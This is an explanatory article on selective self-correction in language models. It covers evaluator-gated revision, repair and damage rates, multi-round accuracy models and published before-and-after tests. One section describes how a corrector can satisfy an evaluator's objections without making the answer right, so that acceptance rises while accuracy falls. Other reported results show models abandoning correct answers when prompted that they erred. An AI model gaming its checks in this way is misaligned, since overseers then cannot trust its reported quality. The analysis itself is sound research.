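# Selective self-correction in language models: gating revision with an evaluator, and when extra rounds help

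## What selective self-correction is

Selective self-correction is a method in which a large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt, revises only some of its answers. After the model writes an answer, an evaluator judges it, and a rule called the gate uses that judgement to determine whether the answer is kept or revised. The evaluator may be the same model under a different prompt, another model, a trained scorer, a test suite or a proof checker. The model that writes the new version is called the corrector, and each revision is a refinement round. Developers revise selectively because every revision takes computing time, and because the prompt that gets a model to fix a mistake can also get it to abandon a correct answer.

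### One round, worked through

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solving problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not attend. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. The model subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which discounted for the absentees twice and gave 9 bags and $18. The researchers then sent a fixed instruction, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and asked for an improved answer. The model multiplied 16 by 0.75, got 12 bags, and gave the correct total of $24.

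The critique before the revision wrongly attributed the error to the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the question, and did not mention the double discount. The revised answer was still correct. Redoing the calculation is sometimes enough to fix a mistake, so a corrected answer is weak evidence that the model located its error.

The same instruction led GPT-3.5 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one on another problem. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, a pack of four costs 5 dollars, and GPT-3.5 had to work out what he spends in 30 days. It first calculated half a pack a day, 2.50 dollars a day and 75 dollars in total, which is correct. On review it noted that a pack lasts two days and reached 2.50 dollars a day again, but then multiplied this daily cost by 15, the number of packs, and got 37.50 dollars. The model had received no new information between the two answers,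 only an instruction that implied the first one contained a mistake. On a third problem, about counting sheep, it apologised for a mistake, repeated the same calculations and got the same correct answer, 260.

A useful gate would have sent the gift-bag answer back for revision and kept the yogurt answer unchanged. This is difficult because both first answers are short, orderly chains of arithmetic with no obvious difference between them.

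### Four outcomes

An answer goes into a round right or wrong and comes out right or wrong. The sheep answer was right and stayed right, the yogurt answer went from right to wrong, and the gift-bag answer went from wrong to right. The remaining case is a wrong answer that stays wrong, either because the corrector repeats it or because it moves to a different wrong answer. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems:

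| | Right after the round | Wrong after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the round | 186 | 44 |
| Wrong before the round | 381 | 708 |

Two rates summarise such a table. The repair rate, written r, is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right: 381 of 1,089, or 35 percent. The damage rate, d, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong: 44 of 230, or 19 percent. Accuracy, A, is the share of right answers before the round, here 17.4 percent, and it rises whenever repairs outnumber damaged answers. In this case it rose to 43.0 percent, even though the round ruined nearly a fifth of the answers that had been right. (A start of 17.4 percent is very low for grade-school arithmetic. Since Zhang scores unreadable answers as wrong, some of the repairs may be answers that the second pass merely put into readable form.)

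Readers of this literature need to check the denominator of each percentage. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, give the four outcomes as shares of all test answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, 8.5 percent of all answers went from right to wrong. Only 11 percent were right to begin with, so the damage rate, the share of right answers that became wrong, was about 77 percent. Accuracy still rose to 13.5 percent, because there were so many wrong answers that a repair rate of about 12 percent outweighed the losses. Many of the first right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second pass would be expected to change.

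### Three designs

The simplest design revises every answer and returns the latest version. It is called fixed-budget refinement when it runs the same number of rounds on every question, regardless of the evaluator's verdict.

In a gated design, an evaluator decides which answers a corrector will revise. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested a simple version. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems, a second model accepted or rejected each solution with a written critique, and Gemini revised only the rejected ones, once. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the gate rejected 28 solutions, 27 of them wrong. Revision corrected 12 of the 27, turned 12 into different wrong answers and left 3 unchanged. The one correct solution stayed correct after revision, and accuracy rose from 52 to 64 percent.

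Two error rates describe the gate's evaluator. The false acceptance rate, m, is the share of wrong answers it passes as right, and the false rejection rate, f, is the share of right answers it flags as wrong. Here the reviewer passed 21 of 48 wrong answers, so m was 44 percent, and flagged 1 of 52 right answers, so f was 2 percent. Some of those acceptances were due to formatting problems, because the program could not read 16 percent of this reviewer's reports and counted them as acceptances.

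In the remaining design, the model writes a revision first, and an acceptance rule then decides whether it replaces the original. *The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) combined such a rule with a gate. A small trained model, the Asker, decides whether an answer needs revision, and another, the Truster, chooses between the original and the revision. On GSM8K, with ChatGPT writing the answers and a 13-billion-parameter Asker deciding when to revise, accuracy rose from 77.7 to 82.2 percent, and adding the Truster raised it to 82.6 percent.

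Only a gate saves the computation of writing a revision, because it decides before the revision exists. An acceptance rule needs both versions, so the system must generate every revision, including those it discards. Having both provides better evidence, since comparing them shows whether the answers agree and, if not, which looks sounder. A gate must predict from the first answer alone whether revision will help, which is different from predicting whether the answer is wrong. As Zhang points out, an uncertain answer may stay wrong after another pass. Bad predictions can forfeit large gains. On Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, always revising took the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, while the gated version stayed at 56.1. Comparing a gate only with the unrevised answers would miss a loss like that.

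The saving also varies. In Zhang's replays, the median reduction in revision text was 56.5 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 2 percent on Corr2Cause, not counting the compute used by the gate itself. Zhang's gate is a small classifier that needs little compute, but a gate that calls another language model can need much more. Tanveer's reviewer eliminated 72 of 100 revisions, yet total usage rose from 668 tokens per problem (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) to 3,511, because the reviewer had to read and judge every solution.

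Some prompts combine judging and revising in a single call. One of Zhang's prompts has the model act as a verifier and output either KEEP with the old answer or CHANGE with a corrected one. This method is selective about which answers change, but it doesn't save any calls because the system runs the prompt for every question.

*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a paper on financial question answering, describes a more recent gate that limits both when the corrector may act and which kinds of edit it may make. The system uses calibration trials to estimate the recovery and damage rates of each kind of edit. It keeps the draft unless some edit has a positive expected gain, and even then permits only an addition or a local replacement. A full rewrite can damage correct passages that the check did not flag.

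### Where the judgement comes from

The easiest evaluator to set up is the model itself, prompted to judge its own answer. The verdict can be a single word, a score or a written critique. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* that a score is easy to build into a system but gives the corrector little information about what to fix, whereas a critique can identify the fault.

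Another signal is the model's confidence, which a system can get by asking the model how sure it is or by measuring the probabilities it assigned to possible tokens as it wrote. In *CoRefine*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) compressed measured confidence to 16 numbers per reasoning trace and trained a small network on them to choose between stopping, rechecking the reasoning and trying another approach. When the network confidently stopped, the answer was right 92.6 percent of the time. Raw confidence can mislead, however. In both models they examined, traces that led to right answers showed higher confidence near the end than traces that led to wrong answers, but slightly lower confidence at the start.

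A reward model is a network trained to score answers, usually on examples labelled for quality. Shridhar and colleagues' Asker is similar. They trained it on answers labelled right or wrong, and it returns a yes or no on whether to revise. A second general-purpose model, such as Tanveer's reviewer, needs no special training.

Tests run a program on chosen inputs, and formal checkers such as proof assistants verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. Their verdicts are reliable within what they cover, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a mathematics system that allows for incomplete checks. It checks answers with computation tools, returns those that pass and revises those that fail. If a revision gives the same answer, the system reworks the check, for example by extending it from some of the candidate solutions to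 all of them.

This list includes both intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no new outside information about its answer, and externally informed correction, in which it does. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying issue as "what the second pass knows that the first did not." A model's own verdict and confidence are intrinsic, while test results, search results and another model's critique come from outside. A trained scorer fits neither category neatly, since it sees only the answer at run time but carries information from its training labels. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, give correction with such models a category of its own.

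Oracle feedback is the extreme case, in which the evaluator checks each answer against the known correct one. When Huang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's GSM8K score rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Without it, the same revision procedure slightly lowered the score. Part of that gap arises because an oracle gate never sends a correct answer back for revision, so revision cannot make it wrong. A deployed system can't use such a gate because it doesn't have the correct answers.

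Current reasoning models also check their work while they are still writing. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports an average of 19.1 checks per trace on steps in progress and 6.1 on a finished answer. These checks happen within a single attempt and are not refinement rounds, but they mean that such a model's "first" answer has often already been partly revised.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 made looped revision popular. One, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), divides the work among an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that writes down what went wrong. These notes go into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the Actor reads before trying again. The loop runs until the Evaluator passes the result or the system reaches a limit. Reflexion scored 91 percent on HumanEval, a test of short Python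 programs, where GPT-4 had scored 80 percent.

The Evaluator differed by task. For programming, it ran unit tests that the model had written. In a text-based household game, one version was a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, it compared the answer with the correct one, so the model did not have to detect its own failures. Kamoi and colleagues therefore class that experiment as oracle feedback.

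In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback. The process stops after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that no more work is needed. Across seven tasks, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. Most of it came from tasks such as dialogue, where human raters preferred GPT-4's refined replies 74.6 percent of the time and its first replies 25.4 percent. On mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5's did not change.

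Madaan and colleagues traced the flat mathematics scores to the evaluator. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94 percent of the problems, although only 74.8 percent of its first answers were right. If both figures cover the same problems, it passed at least three quarters of its own wrong answers, so the corrector had few chances to fix or spoil an answer. When an external source identified the wrong answers, revision raised the score by more than 5 points. Few deployed systems have a source that reliable. Most designers must work with evaluators that pass some wrong answers and correctors that spoil some right ones, so they need to know when another round will raise final accuracy.

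## Probability models of repeated revision and of the evaluator that gates it

Whether another round of revision helps depends on a few rates that a developer can measure on questions with known answers. The calculation is exact for a single round, but forecasts for later rounds need further assumptions, some of which fail in practice.

### One round without a gate

Take a set of answers of which a share A is right, and have a corrector revise every one. The round repairs a share r of the wrong answers, which adds (1 − A)r to accuracy, and damages a share d of the right ones, which subtracts Ad. Accuracy changes by

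(1 − A)r − Ad

This is positive when (1 − A)r exceeds Ad. Dividing both by (1 − A)d gives the condition for a gain:

r/d > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that an answer was right before the round, which are 1 when half the answers are right and 4 when 80 percent are. Llama-3.1-8B gained so much on GSM8K, despite changing 19 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, because its r/d of 1.8 was well above its starting odds of 0.2.

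Four groups gave this condition in 2026 in different notation. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, present it as a rule for when to iterate. Zhang writes out the change in accuracy and leaves the inequality implicit. Wu, Shen and colleagues, in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, solve for accuracy to get A < r/(r + d), and apply it to the probability that a particular answer is right. Reitich, in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the condition for any added model call and notes that Liu and Meng reached it independently.

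| | Repair rate | Damage rate | Condition for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Meng | ECR | EIR | ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc) |
| Zhang | RecoveryRate | HarmRate | (1 − Acc₀) × RecoveryRate > Acc₀ × HarmRate |
| Wu and colleagues | α | β | b < α/(α + β) |
| Reitich | c | γ | c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀) |

Accurate models are the easiest to harm because they have many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to repair. For revision to raise accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate when the model is 75 percent accurate, and more than 19 times when it is 95 percent accurate. Since the repair rate cannot exceed 1, revision will lower the accuracy of a 95 percent accurate model whenever the damage rate is above 1/19, or about 5 percent.

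Reitich applies this to a result from Huang and colleagues, in which one round of intrinsic self-correction took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the round damaged between 8 and 17 right answers. The two totals are compatible with a repair rate as low as zero or as high as 100 percent, so there is good reason to publish all four outcomes.

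The rates also depend on the set-up, including what the corrector reads. Reitich had Llama 3.2, a small open model, solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading worked solutions by Mistral, another small open model. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and damaged 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and damaged 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent.

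### Many rounds

If r and d stay the same from round to round, the accuracy after each round is

new A = A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r = r + (1 − r − d)A

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance, at r/(r + d). A single round raises accuracy that is below this value and lowers accuracy that is above it, so further rounds move accuracy towards it from either side. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − d.

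With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the limit is 75 percent and the multiplier is 0.6. A model that starts at 80 percent goes to 78, 76.8 and 76.1, losing less each time. A model that starts at 40 percent climbs to 54, 62.4 and 67.4 on its way to the same place. (If r + d is greater than 1, the multiplier is negative and accuracy jumps from one side of the limit to the other.)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had published this model the year before. They write accuracy after t rounds as

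Acc_t = Upp − α^t (Upp − Acc₀)

In Yang and colleagues' notation, Upp is the limit, r/(r + d), and α is the multiplier, 1 − r − d. Wu and colleagues instead use α for the repair rate. A higher repair rate makes Yang and colleagues' α smaller and convergence faster. Ten rounds leave about 35 percent of the original distance to the limit when Yang and colleagues' α is 0.9, and practically none when it is 0.2.

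To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and then ran the five rounds. They tested only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. They compared the predicted and measured curves by eye, and the curves lay close together. In a more demanding test, they varied Llama3-8B-Instruct's starting accuracy from 0 to 100 percent by planting right and wrong first answers. The curves converged on the same final value, as the formula predicts.

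They call the limit an upper bound, but this is accurate only for a model that starts below it. Prompting Llama3-8B-Instruct with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K made it abandon more right answers. The limit fell below the starting accuracy, and the score declined towards the limit.

The limit is also an average over questions, and a system can sometimes beat it by voting. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same two-state model to justify running many long revision chains in parallel and taking the majority answer. If r exceeds d, each chain ends up right more than half the time, and a vote over enough independent chains will almost always be right. But this only works if r exceeds d on the question being voted on. Averages of r = 0.3 and d = 0.1 can include many questions that the model never repairs, and voting on those questions confirms the wrong answer.

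### Adding the gate

Now let an evaluator decide which answers the corrector sees. It flags a share 1 − m of the wrong answers, of which the corrector repairs r, and a share f of the right ones, of which the corrector damages d. The change in accuracy becomes

(1 − A)(1 − m)r − Afd

and the condition for a gain becomes

(r/d) × (1 − m)/f > A/(1 − A)

The gate multiplies r/d by (1 − m)/f, which is how many times more likely the evaluator is to flag a wrong answer than a right one. An evaluator that catches 70 percent of wrong answers and flags 10 percent of right ones multiplies r/d by 7. This can make a harmful corrector useful without changing the corrector.

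An uninformative evaluator flags right and wrong answers equally often, so 1 − m equals f and the multiplier is 1. Gating then multiplies the whole change by f and keeps its sign. A random gate on a harmful corrector therefore does less harm than revising every answer, so the evaluator can look skilled if the only comparison is with unconditional revision.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same identity and checks it on molecular formulas. Of the model's original claims, 22 percent were wrong. The detector flagged 82 percent of these, and 97 percent of the flagged ones were correct once the system supplied the reference value. The predicted remaining error is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5 percent, and the measured error was 4 percent. The 97 percent repair rate depends on the reference value. For rare facts that the model never learned, the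 study puts the repair rate without a reference near zero, so better detection does not improve accuracy.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with A = 0.8, r = 0.3, d = 0.1, m = 0.3 and f = 0.1. It starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones.

Revising all 1,000 answers repairs 60 of the 200 wrong ones and damages 80 of the 800 right ones, so the number of right answers falls from 800 to 780. Revising everything raises accuracy only if the ratio of the repair rate r to the damage rate d exceeds the odds that an initial answer is right. Here r/d is 0.3/0.1, or 3, and the odds are 800/200, or 4.

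With the gate, the evaluator flags 140 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, 220 in all. The corrector repairs 42 of the 140 and damages 8 of the 80, leaving 834 right answers. Compared with revising everything, the gate misses 18 repairs but prevents damage to 72 right answers. The multiplier of 7 raises the ratio from 3 to 21, far above the odds of 4.

Many systems go further and loop until acceptance: the evaluator judges each revised answer, and an answer that passes leaves the loop for good. After the first round the 220 revised answers consist of 114 right and 106 wrong. The evaluator flags about 11 of the right ones and 74 of the wrong ones, the corrector repairs 22 and damages 1, and the total reaches 855. Further rounds add less and less:

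| Round | Right, revising everything | Answers the gated loop revises | Right, gated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | – | 800 |
| 1 | 780 | 220 | 834 |
| 2 | 768 | 86 | 855 |
| 3 | 761 | 40 | 866 |
| 4 | 756 | 20 | 871 |
| 5 | 754 | 10 | 874 |
| Limit | 750 | 385 in total | 877 |

The evaluator accepted all 123 answers that are still wrong at the end. It accepted 60 of them at the first check, before any revision, and the other 63 at later checks. Removing false rejections (f = 0) would raise the limit only from 877 to 882. Removing false acceptances (m = 0) would raise it to 1,000, because a wrong answer could then never leave the loop and the corrector would eventually fix it. If this system's designer intends to keep looping and can improve only one of the evaluator's error rates, they should therefore reduce m.

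*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same ceiling in practice. Its gate accepted programs that passed public tests, and separate final tests then graded them. Of the answers accepted at the first check, 17 of 54 from the model Ornith and 9 of 49 from Gemma failed the final tests. Even a perfect corrector couldn't have fixed those, because the gate never sent them for revision. These are shares of accepted answers, so they do not measure m. In the thousand-question example, m is 30 percent, but only 60 of the 780 answers accepted at first, or 8 percent, are wrong.

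### From a verdict to a stopping rule

A verdict can also be read as evidence about a single answer. *Odds Law* (2026) states that acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a fixed ratio, (1 − f)/m, which here is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Starting odds of 4 (80 percent) become 12 (92 percent). A flag multiplies the odds by f/(1 − m), or 1/7, which lowers the probability to 36 percent. Revision by this corrector raises expected accuracy only when the answers are less than r/(r + d), or 75 percent, right to begin with. The full pool is 80 percent right, so revising all of it would lower accuracy. The gate works because it picks out the flagged answers, which are below break-even, and leaves the accepted ones alone.

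Wu and colleagues build a stopping rule from this idea. Their model has the same four parameters, m, f, r and d. In each round the system queries the evaluator several times about the current answer and counts the acceptances. It starts from a belief b, the probability that the answer is right, and multiplies the corresponding odds by (1 − f)/m for each acceptance and by f/(1 − m) for each rejection. It then computes the expected gain from one more revision:

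(1 − b)r − bd

The system revises if the gain is positive, which happens when b < r/(r + d). Otherwise, it stops and returns the current answer. After a revision, the belief that the new answer is correct starts at b(1 − d) + (1 − b)r, and the next set of votes updates it.

With the thousand-question rates and eight votes per round, the number Wu and colleagues used, an initial belief of 80 percent rises to 98 percent if six votes accept the answer, and the system stops. If four accept, the belief falls to 12 percent and the system revises. If five accept, the belief is 74 percent, just below the boundary of 75, so the system revises even though most of the votes were in favour. The expected gain is then less than half a percentage point, which hardly justifies revising. Wu and colleagues allow for this with a minimum gain, τ, which moves the boundary to (r − τ)/(r + d). Requiring a gain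 of 2 percentage points would lower the boundary to 70 percent, so the system would keep the answer.

With the rates Wu and colleagues measured, the boundary was 95 percent for an undisturbed corrector, which seldom damaged anything, and 29 percent when they corrupted the corrector's copy of the problem. A belief of 60 percent would call for revision in the first case and stopping in the second, so no single confidence threshold can be right for both. By design, the rule also compares stopping now with exactly one more round and ignores any rounds after that.

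### Why acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

Developers often cannot see accuracy, but they can always see how many answers the evaluator accepts. Wu and colleagues relate the two. The evaluator accepts a share 1 − f of right answers and a share m of wrong ones, so

acceptance = m + (1 − m − f)A

The quantity in brackets, which they call J, measures how well the evaluator separates right from wrong. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for a useless one. In the example, J is 0.6 and the acceptance rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 78 percent.

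While m and f stay fixed and J is positive, acceptance and accuracy rise and fall together, apart from sampling noise. They can move in opposite directions if the evaluator's error rates change during the loop. Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent while m doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, because the newly wrong answers are more persuasive than the old ones. Acceptance then rises from 78 to 81 percent. This is plausible when the corrector revises in response to the evaluator's objections, since it can remove what the evaluator objected to without making the answer right. A negative J would have the same effect, because the evaluator would then accept wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

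A loop that runs until acceptance can show the same divergence even with constant rates, because it counts an answer as accepted once it has passed one check. For example, a model might start at 95 percent accuracy but correct poorly, with r = 0.1 and d = 0.5. With the same evaluator as before, the share of answers accepted rises from 87 percent at the first check to 100 percent by the end, while accuracy falls from 95 to about 92 percent.

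### An evaluator near chance

The boundary r/(r + d) does not depend on the evaluator's error rates, so it stays the same when the evaluator is weak. But a weak evaluator makes it harder for the system to tell which side of the boundary an answer is on. As J approaches zero, both ratios in the belief update approach 1, so the votes barely change the belief.

In practice the result is worse than having no information, because the system has to estimate m and f. Wu and colleagues estimate them without labels by assuming that the vote counts come from two groups, right answers with a high acceptance rate and wrong answers with a low one, and fitting both. When the two rates are nearly equal, the vote counts don't distinguish the groups, and the fit can produce almost any estimate. Their Llama-3-8B evaluator accepted 39 percent of votes on right answers and 36 percent on wrong ones, a J of 0.03.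 Its true false rejection rate was 0.61, but the fit gave 0.27 from 120 samples and 0.08 from 300, so the estimate got worse with more data.

This evaluator typically accepts a right answer in three of eight votes. With the true rates, that result leaves the belief that the answer is right at its starting value of 80 percent. With the fitted f of 0.08, the five rejections count as overwhelming evidence of a mistake, and the belief falls below 1 percent. That is below this corrector's boundary of 5 percent, so the system revises an answer it should have kept, using a corrector that damages 94 percent of right answers.

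For a simplified version of the loop, Wu and colleagues show that the number of calibration samples needed grows with 1/J². An evaluator with a J of 0.03 therefore needs roughly 200 times as many samples as another of their evaluators, which had a J of 0.46. A large estimation error does no harm if it leaves the decision on the same side of the boundary, as happened with their Mistral evaluator, whose false acceptance rate they underestimated by 0.66. But when J is near 0, they advise abandoning the estimate and replacing the current best answer only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes.

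### Do the rates stay constant?

Every result beyond the first round assumes that r and d stay constant. Yang and colleagues found that both were nearly constant over repeated rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct. But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's repair rate dropped from 41.5 percent in the first round to 3.2 percent in the fifth, while its damage rate stayed low.

The average repair rate should fall from round to round when questions differ in difficulty, even if the rate for each question never changes. Suppose the average of r = 0.3 comes from 100 wrong answers with a repair rate of 0.6 and 100 that the corrector never repairs. The first round repairs 60 of the 200, or 30 percent. The second repairs 24 of the remaining 140, or 17 percent, because only 40 of them are fixable. The third repairs about 8 percent of those still wrong. In the gated example, this mixture still gives 834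 right answers after one round, so a single-round test can't distinguish it from a uniform repair rate of 0.3, but the loop's limit falls from 877 to about 853.

This may also explain why the two groups disagree. When a model often changes right answers to wrong ones, easy questions keep returning to the pool of wrong answers and keep the average repair rate up. Qwen2.5-3B damaged only about 2 percent of right answers, so few easy errors came back once they were fixed. The published figures fit this explanation, though neither group tested it.

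Studies of code have found similar results. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten attempts at repairing their own programs, and 53 percent of the total gain came at the first attempt. In 38 to 49 percent of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program all ten times. Showing the model its full history of attempts did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 points on the hardest benchmark.

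The corrector's behaviour can change too. *RefineBench* (2025) found that after the first turn, DeepSeek-R1 cut its reasoning by 69.7 percent and did much less checking, and its refinement scores declined over the same turns. A repair rate from the first turn would overstate how often that model repairs errors later.

Rates can also be inaccurate for a different mix of questions. Reitich used average rates from one set of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on another, and was off by 0.8 points on average when both had the same mix of difficulty levels. When he reweighted the second set to a single level, the error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. On GSM8K, which has no difficulty labels, question length and similar features hardly helped to separate the groups.

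### Do the evaluator's errors repeat?

The loop calculation assumes that verdicts are independent, so a wrong answer has a 30 percent chance of passing each time the evaluator checks it. But an evaluator may miss a certain kind of mistake every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each answer its own false acceptance rate. Answers with a rate near 1 are mistakes that the model tends to make and the evaluator fails to catch, and repeated checks do little to remove them.

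Blind spots weaken the case for counting votes. Suppose the evaluator passes every wrong answer on 30 percent of the questions and catches every wrong answer on the rest. The average m is still 0.3. The belief update assumes independent errors, so if all eight votes accept an answer, it puts the probability that the answer is right above 99.9 percent. The true probability is 85 percent, because all eight votes will accept any wrong answer inside the blind spot. With a boundary of 95 percent, the system would keep answers it should revise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated votes may be correlated and describe independence as an approximation.

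For a loop that runs until acceptance, the same blind spot raises the limit from 877 to 937. The 60 wrong answers that passed the first check remain, but the other 140 can no longer be accepted while wrong, so the loop revises them until they are right. This needs about 600 revisions instead of 385, and the gain disappears if the corrector can't fix the 140 at all. The average m is therefore not enough to predict a loop's limit.

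*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) splits errors in this way for loops in which corrections generalise to other cases. In its synthetic study, errors inside the blind spot made up 33.4 percent of all answers and detectable errors 10.3 percent. Repeated correction directly reduces only the detectable errors, which would leave an error floor of 33.4 percent. The measured floor was 24.9 percent because part of the improvement carried over into the blind spot. There is no obvious way for this to happen when answers are revised one at a time without retraining the model.

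### Are flagged answers as repairable as the rest?

The gated formula uses the same r and d for flagged answers as for all answers, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same. An evaluator may flag mostly obvious mistakes, which are easy to fix, or mostly hard problems, which the corrector also gets wrong. The right answers it flags may be the ones that a revision is most likely to make wrong.

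Repairability varies widely between tasks. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Repairability also varies with the type of error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classed 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, against 22 percent for the stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in the set-up or logic. DeepSeek's repair rate levelled off at 20 percent after one round, while GPT-3.5's kept rising to 68 percent by the third. If stronger models generally make errors that are harder to repair, they have a lower r, even though their higher accuracy means they need a higher r/d to gain from revision.

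The thousand-question example is sensitive to this. If the corrector repairs only 15 percent of the flagged wrong answers and damages 30 percent of the flagged right ones, it repairs 21 answers and damages 24. The gate's gain of 34 answers becomes a loss of 3, even though the evaluator is as accurate as before. Wu and colleagues' rule can go wrong in the same way, because they estimate r and d from runs in which the corrector revised every answer, then apply them to only the answers that the votes select.

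A developer can avoid the assumption for a single round by measuring r and d on the flagged answers. Zhang's accounting does this with counts. The gate's gain over keeping every answer is the number of repairs it allows minus the number of right answers it allows the corrector to damage, divided by the number of questions. Its gain over revising everything is the number of right answers it protects from damage minus the number of repairs it blocks, divided by the same total. The first comparison requires revisions of only the flagged answers, and the second also requires revisions of the answers the gate would have kept.

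## Before-and-after tests of revision without a gate

Repair and damage rates usually come from a before-and-after test. Researchers give a model questions with known answers, score its first answers, have it revise every one, and score the revisions. Because no evaluator selects which answers to revise, the change in score depends only on the model, the prompts and the questions. Some tests use two calls per question, one to answer and one to revise. Others add a call in between to write a critique.

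Published results range from heavy losses to gains of 30 points. Most of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in the models' initial accuracy, but some comes from flaws in the tests.

### The losses of 2023

The test by Huang and colleagues did the most to make researchers doubt self-correction. They used the three-call version for up to two rounds. After the second round, every model scored below its first answers on every dataset. Some of the scores, in percent:

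| Model and dataset | First answers | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5's score on it halved after one round of revision, so the model must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question. A prompt that hints at a mistake encourages the model to switch to one of them. On GSM8K, which has no answer options, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7 percent of the time.

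The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell 18.5 points in one round when it was told to report any serious problems, but only 4 when told "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell half a point with the second prompt, which is one question out of 200.

GPT-4's drop in accuracy on GSM8K is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so they vary from run to run. Under the bounds that Reitich worked out, GPT-4 could have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, which is unlikely to be chance, or it could have changed 17 and corrected nine, which could plausibly be chance. The evidence of harm is much stronger for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA.

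These losses contradicted earlier reports of gains, which Huang and colleagues traced to oracle feedback. Reflexion's question-answering test and RCI, a method that prompts for criticism and then an improved answer, had used the known answers to determine when to stop revising. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent with this feedback, but was 41.8 percent after two rounds without it.

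Very little of the oracle gain requires any reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed among the remaining options each time the oracle rejected an answer would find the right one within two tries half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8 percent to 87.9 percent, less than two points below GPT-3.5's result with the oracle.

With an oracle, GPT-4 went from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K. Reitich points out that the procedure never revised a right answer, so the gain must come from correcting exactly four wrong ones. Protecting right answers therefore mattered more than correcting wrong ones, since the same model had only 183 right after its first round without the oracle.

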